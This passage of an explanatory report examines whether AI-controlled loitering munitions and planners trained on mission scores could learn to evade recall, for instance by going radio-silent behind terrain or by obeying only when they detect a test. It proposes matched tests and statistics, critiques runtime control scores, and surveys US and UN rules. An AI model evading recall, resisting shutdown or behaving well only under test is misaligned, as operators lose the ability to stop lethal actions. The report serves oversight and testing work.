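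If training includes both air defences and recalls, the log would show only that flights behind the ridge scored well. To separate their effects, developers would have to train otherwise identical policies with and without each.

### How buyers can recreate the incentive

The main reply to this view is that jamming and commanders' choices are linked to the incentive to evade recall. If designers and buyers count targets destroyed but not recalls obeyed, they reward weapons that can't be stopped, much as a mission score rewards a policy for evading recall.

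The table shows the results of 100 missions for three designs of a hypothetical munition that succeeds in 80% of the missions it flies to the end. In this example, operators want to recall one mission in five and are always right to do so, and jamming blocks the link in half of all missions. The score in the last column is 10 points for each good strike, minus 40 for each strike the operator wanted to stop.

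| Design | Targets destroyed | Strikes the operator wanted to stop | Value of the strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks off when the link fails | 32 | 0 | 320 |
| Continues when the link fails | 72 | 8 | 320 |
| Has no receiver | 80 | 16 | 0 |

A buyer who counts only targets destroyed will choose the munition with no receiver, which destroys eight more than the design that continues when the link fails. An operator would have spared all eight. If the buyer also counts the harm from bad strikes, the munition with no receiver is the worst of the three. The other two tie at these values, so which is better depends on the penalty for a bad strike, and a harsher penalty would favour the design that breaks off.

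The contest in this example can produce a weapon that evades recall even if nobody wants one. Keeping whichever prototype destroys the most targets works like the evolution strategies that Langlois and Everitt tested, which favour variants that score well regardless of why. The advantage of removing the receiver could be larger than the table shows, because removing it also saves weight and money. CSIS reports a threefold or fourfold improvement in strike success from autonomous navigation, and a gain of that size would put pressure on any army to accept a weaker communications link.

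Small Wars Journal expects the pressure to come from the front line as well. Commanders may decide that removing the human is a practical necessity and not wait for formal approval, so practice could change faster than policy. Software updates make this easier because they can give existing drones new capabilities without the purchase of new weapons.

Buyers have reasons to want recall. A weapon that an operator can call back is less likely to kill its own side's soldiers, and some munitions can be reused if they are recalled. These benefits influence a purchase only if somebody measures them, and a demonstration in which every target is valid gives buyers no chance to credit a weapon for turning back.

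### More autonomy leaves more room for evasion

Adapting weapons to jamming can also remove a practical obstacle to learned evasion. An ordinary remote-controlled drone cannot hit anything without its operator. If it flew behind a ridge, it would lose the operator's steering along with any recall, so it would learn from a mission-completion reward to stay in contact. Once the drone can navigate and recognise targets without a link, and has permission to attack without one, losing contact no longer ruins the mission. In the original example without air defences, hiding then earns 77 points and staying in contact earns 64.

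A drone with no receiver, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, can't receive a recall order, so it has none to evade. Weapons that have a link but can operate without it offer the most opportunity for evasion. Examples are the MS001, which has a radio modem, and drones like those near Bakhmut, if a learned policy controlled when they went silent. The accounts of these weapons don't describe policies trained on a mission score, so the danger is that developers might add such policies to these designs.

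Jamming can also weaken the incentive to hide from the operator. If jamming blocks a share j of all recalls, hiding can prevent only the rest, and in the original example the gain from hiding falls from 16 points to 16 × (1 − j). Once jamming blocks more than about 81% of recalls, that gain is smaller than the 3 points lost on the detour. Training under such heavy jamming would be unlikely to teach a munition to hide, though it could still gain points by ignoring the few orders that arrived.

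If a weapon did learn to avoid contact, its owners might struggle to find out. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons operating with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, adds that on jammed missions nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted, even after the strike. An onboard recorder would not help much if the munition exploded as planned. Investigators would know that contact had stopped before the attack, but might not be able to tell whether the cause was the enemy's jamming, the designers' lost-link rule or the weapon's own choice of route.

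## Testing whether a weapon obeys recall, and what the rules require

If a munition flies behind a ridge, stops communicating and then destroys its target, every side in this debate can explain what happened. Testers can fly the mission again and change one condition at a time, which investigators who find the wreckage can't do.

The views predict different test results. If mission rewards teach evasion, the munition should behave differently when an operator can recall it, and the difference should grow with the value of the target. If real weapons lack the means or the motive to evade recall, the operator's ability to recall them should not change their behavior. If faults and jamming are the main problem, recalls should fail about as often for a minor target as for a valuable one. And if a better objective, learning method or recall credit removes the incentive, policies trained that way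 should show a smaller difference than one trained on mission points alone.

### The same policy with and without recall

The developers first freeze the policy so that it can't learn from the test. Testers then prepare a few hundred simulated missions, each with its own terrain, weather, air defences and target, and fly every mission twice. An operator can recall the munition on only one of the two flights, but the rest of the radio link, including video and navigation updates, works on both. If testers cut the whole link, the munition might change its route because it had lost something else, such as navigation updates, rather than because it could no longer be recalled.

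Suppose the munition is out of contact for the following share of its flight, and the testers remove the air defences for two more flights.

| | Operator can recall the munition | Operator can't recall it |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences present | 60% | 35% |
| Air defences removed | 30% | 5% |

The terrain, weather and defences are the same across each row, so they can't explain the 25-point difference. Only the ability to recall the munition changes, which suggests that it learned to evade recall. If both figures in the top row were 60%, the munition would be equally silent whether or not anyone could recall it, which would suggest that it learned radio silence to survive. The bottom row tests that explanation, because silence learned for survival should mostly disappear when nothing is shooting at the munition.

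Equal silence on the two flights is weaker evidence than a difference, because the test detects only evasion that depends on something the policy can observe. A language-model planner can read in its briefing whether the commander has kept the power to recall. A small flight policy may have no such input, in which case it would fly the same route both times, even if it had learned to hide from recalls in training. To test a policy like that, developers have to vary the training instead. They train some copies on missions with recalls and others on the same missions without them, then compare their routes. They need several copies of each kind, because two training runs can differ by chance.

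Testers should compare routes and contact only until an order goes out. After that, a munition that obeys flies home and its twin doesn't, so their routes differ for a harmless reason. The simplest solution is to include many flights on which the operator could recall the munition but never does.

Testers can measure compliance and delay only by sending real recall orders. For each one, the test software should log when the operator sent it, when the receiver picked it up, when it reached the policy and when the policy first issued a command that departed from the attack. An order that never reached the receiver suggests a problem with the link or the route. One that the receiver picked up but never passed on suggests a software fault, like the one that sent the Fire Scout towards Washington. Only the interval between the last two logged times measures how the policy responded to the order.

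Testers can't vary the mission's value directly, because a frozen policy earns no points during a test. They have to vary what the policy observes, for instance by using a missile launcher that earned 100 points in training and a truck that earned 10. In the original munition example, preventing recall is worth 16 points on a mission against the launcher and 1.6 against the truck, while the detour loses 3 points either way. A policy that had learned exactly what its score rewarded would take the detour on the way to the launcher and stay in contact on the way to the truck. Real policies generalise less neatly, so evasion is more likely to increase gradually with the target's value than to switch on suddenly. A broken receiver would not make the weapon's behaviour depend on the target's value.

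Tests need a separate control for distance to the target. A munition that gets a recall 250 metres from impact has about five seconds to turn, and may be too heavy and fast to do so in time. Testers can compare its response to the recall with its response to an order to attack a more valuable target that requires an equally hard turn. If it starts turning within one second for the more valuable target but takes four seconds for the recall, the airframe doesn't explain the delay.

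### How many trials are enough

If the munition obeys all 300 recalls that the operator sends, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

In general, the upper limit p after n trials without a failure comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, testers need 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure makes the 1% limit more expensive as well, since testers then need 473 trials in all to support it.

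These figures are for one set of conditions. If testers spread 300 trials evenly over three target values and four distances, each of the 12 combinations gets 25. Completing 25 trials without a failure only shows that the failure rate for that combination is below about 11%. This matters because the theory predicts that failures will cluster. A munition that ignored one recall in ten during its final dive at the most valuable target, and obeyed every other order, would complete all 300 trials without a failure about 7% of the time. Running 300 trials for each combination would take 3,600 flights.

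Comparing routes requires a separate sample-size calculation. If the munition hides on 10% of flights when nobody can recall it and on 20% when somebody can, testers need about 200 flights of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it hides on only 12% of flights when somebody can recall it, they need about 3,800 of each kind. Flying matched pairs can reduce these numbers because much of the variation between missions cancels out.

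For language-model planners, failure rates near 1% are a realistic concern. The lowest average rate of noncompliance with stop orders that Biyani and colleagues found was 0.8%. A planner with that rate would complete a 300-trial test without a failure about 9% of the time.

These calculations assume independent trials. If a frozen policy and its simulator use no randomness, repeating a mission from the same starting conditions reproduces the same flight, so a thousand repeats count as one trial. If the landscape largely determines whether the munition hides, testers may also learn little more from three hundred flights over ten landscapes than from ten flights.

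### When a test differs from a mission

The 95% confidence applies only to missions like those in the test. Running 3,000 missions in a simulator is easy, but if the simulator represents terrain and radio crudely, the result will be precise but will describe conditions unlike those in the field. The Norwegian agents, for instance, drove jerkily when moved from the simulator to the real THeMIS vehicle. A munition might similarly obey recall at once in simulation but too late in the air. A smaller number of live flights with inert warheads can check whether delays and radio contact match the simulator's predictions. In war, the enemy also has some influence over the conditions and will look for those in which recall fails, and random sampling does not protect against this.

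A weapon may also behave differently in a test than on a mission because something distinguishes the two. If a practice warhead sends a different status code from a live one, a policy can respond to the code without understanding what a test is. If developers selected the policy for passing inspections, it may respond to the practice code by cooperating. Langlois and Everitt's modified-action model predicts this behavior when training rewards only the total score, and they cite an earlier agent that learned to fool the automated filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

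A language-model planner has more clues that could reveal a test, such as an invented place name, an unusually tidy map or a recall that arrives when disobeying is most tempting. Testers can reduce these clues by replaying recorded inputs from real operations and sending recalls over the ordinary command channel. They can also give the planner the same mission twice and state in only one version that it is a test. If the planner obeys more often when told, its good record in other tests deserves less trust. If the statement makes no difference, the planner may still have recognised both versions as tests.

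### Measuring control during a mission

Another response is to keep testing after deployment. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo proposes that a separate system occasionally send agents *control probes*, which are small corrections that have no practical importance but look the same as routine commands. If an agent can't tell probes from real orders, it can't behave well only when it is being tested.

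Probes are a weak test of obedience because an agent loses little by complying with them. It therefore gains little by preventing the correction, and the evasion inequality predicts that it will obey. A planner could comply with a hundred requests to move a camera slightly and still disregard an order to give up a target. Probes are better at finding broken links and agents whose picture of the situation has drifted from their operator's.

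Sahoo calls the measure of absorbed corrections the *Correction Impact Ratio*, where 1 means full compliance, and proposes that certification require a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones. These thresholds fit a recall poorly. A planner ordered to recall ten munitions that recalled only nine would score 0.9 and pass, even though the tenth continued to its target.

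The ratio feeds into a *Control Quality Score*, which the system would update throughout a mission. The score combines six measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it compares or counts | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive alignment | The operator's intended meaning and the agent's interpretation | 0.7 |
| Correction impact | The Correction Impact Ratio as a share of its target, up to 1 | 0.6 |
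| Epistemic alignment | The agent's confidence in its assessments and the operator's | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility remaining | How much of its allowance for irreversible actions the agent has left | 0.3 |
| Synchronisation freshness | Time since the agent and operator last confirmed the agent's state | 0.5 |
| Swarm coherence | The share of agents that respond and behave consistently | 0.7 |

The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a good result on one measure can't offset a bad one on another. Above 0.8 the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 the operators monitor it more closely. Below 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions, which would rule out an attack. Below 0.2 they have to adopt a safe behaviour that people chose in advance.

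In Sahoo's invented mission, the surveillance drone that only partly obeyed its commander has a ratio of 0.4. This is below the 0.6 target for a moderate correction, but dividing it by that target gives 0.67, which is above the alert level. The overall score falls to 0.58 and triggers restrictions only because the false sensor data has also moved the drones' beliefs away from the commander's, and the measure of their beliefs is 0.58.

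This gap is serious because a mission reward can lead an agent to resist an order even when it agrees with its operator about every fact. If the drone in the example had agreed on every fact, the overall score would have been 0.67. The commander would have monitored the drones more closely but left their normal permissions in place, even though one of them had disregarded most of an order. A stricter threshold for recalls, or a rule that treats any incomplete recall as a failure, would fix this.

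The invented mission also unfolds slowly. The drones spend about five minutes under restrictions before the commander's remedies take effect, and scheduled checks come every 15 minutes. A loitering munition could finish its dive in far less time, so the score is more useful for a planner, or for a munition that is still circling, than for one already diving.

Neither measure identifies the cause of a poor response, but testers could combine the Correction Impact Ratio with the matched test. They would give an agent the same evidence and order in two missions and change only the target's value. If the ratio were 0.95 for the truck and 0.6 for the launcher, differences in what the agent believed would be unlikely to explain the gap.

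### What American rules require

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. It requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. Under the directive's abort rule, a weapon that can't do this has to end the engagement itself or get further input from an operator before it continues. The directive also requires controls that give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

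Only some of the weapons the directive covers give an operator a veto. Those it calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons let the operator intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Officials can also approve autonomous weapons without that supervision, after a review by senior leaders.

According to Breaking Defense (2023), the rewrite expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. One of the principles, which the Pentagon first adopted in 2020, is that AI should be "governable". The directive's call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways comes from this principle. Under the same principle, engineers should also build systems that can detect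 and avoid unintended consequences.

The governable principle comes closer to addressing learned evasion than the rule on ending engagements does, because a munition that hides from its operator is showing unintended behaviour. But someone has to recognise the behaviour before responding to it, and flying low behind a ridge looks like competent tactics. By the time the operator becomes suspicious, the order to disengage might not reach the munition.

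The directive's testing rules are broad enough to include a matched test. They call for realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, and for analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour in complex surroundings. If machine learning changes how a system operates, it has to be tested again. However, the rules don't require testing whether training gave a weapon an incentive to avoid its operator. If a munition obeyed every recall it received on a test range, that would show that its switch works, but it could still have learned to stay where recalls don't arrive.

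The directive's wording may soon change, because the White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days. In July 2026, a writer in Just Security described the update as pending and wanted clearer definitions, including for AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. The current text leaves unclear how the rules for a weapon apply to a planner that commands several weapons but carries none itself.

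Congress may add its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would write the Pentagon's review process into law. Weapons would need methods for human intervention or termination, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

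The committee's draft doesn't require a test for a learned incentive either, but the repository could help investigators find such an incentive. They can learn very little from one late response to a recall. With a few hundred reports, they might find that late responses were more common near valuable targets, provided that crews also recorded the recalls that worked. The weak point is staffing, because the bill would give the job of testing these weapons in realistic conditions to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

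### The Geneva negotiations

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. A group of government experts spent three years drafting what the treaty's members call "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the result will be legally binding.

The draft that the group took into its last session, in late August 2026, went further on recall than many national policies. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists what its paragraph 36 included under human judgement and control:

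- oversight by a responsible chain of command
- limits on the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of attacks
- an assurance that only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The assurance about mission parameters would help with a planner that redefines its task after a recall, but less with a munition that keeps its assigned target and only changes its route. The last item, like the American directive's governable principle, requires an ability to stop the weapon. It does not address whether the weapon might have learned to avoid the order.

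According to the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the draft also called for tests in realistic and variable environments, and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. A government could read this as covering a matched test, since testers could vary whether an operator can recall the weapon, but nothing in the provisions the ICRC describes would oblige it to do so. The emphasis on selecting and engaging targets could even lead testers to overlook the munition's route and radio, where evasion is most likely to show.

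Some governments objected to requiring that a human be able to intervene throughout an attack. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that such a requirement contradicts the notion of autonomy and is impossible to meet in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A commander could meet that standard by choosing the right weapon, target and area before launch, even if no one could recall the weapon afterwards.

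The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, a day after the date of a revised draft listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The July wording on deactivation is therefore an unreliable guide to what governments accepted. The chair said the agreed text still required control and human judgement, along with measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. Türkiye stated for the record, according to another United Nations transcript, that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

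On 21 November the treaty's members agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but any one country can block a decision because the convention requires consensus. A government that wants matched tests before 2028 will probably have to write them into its own purchasing contracts, where it can require the manufacturer to hand over the frozen policy, simulator and training records needed for the tests.
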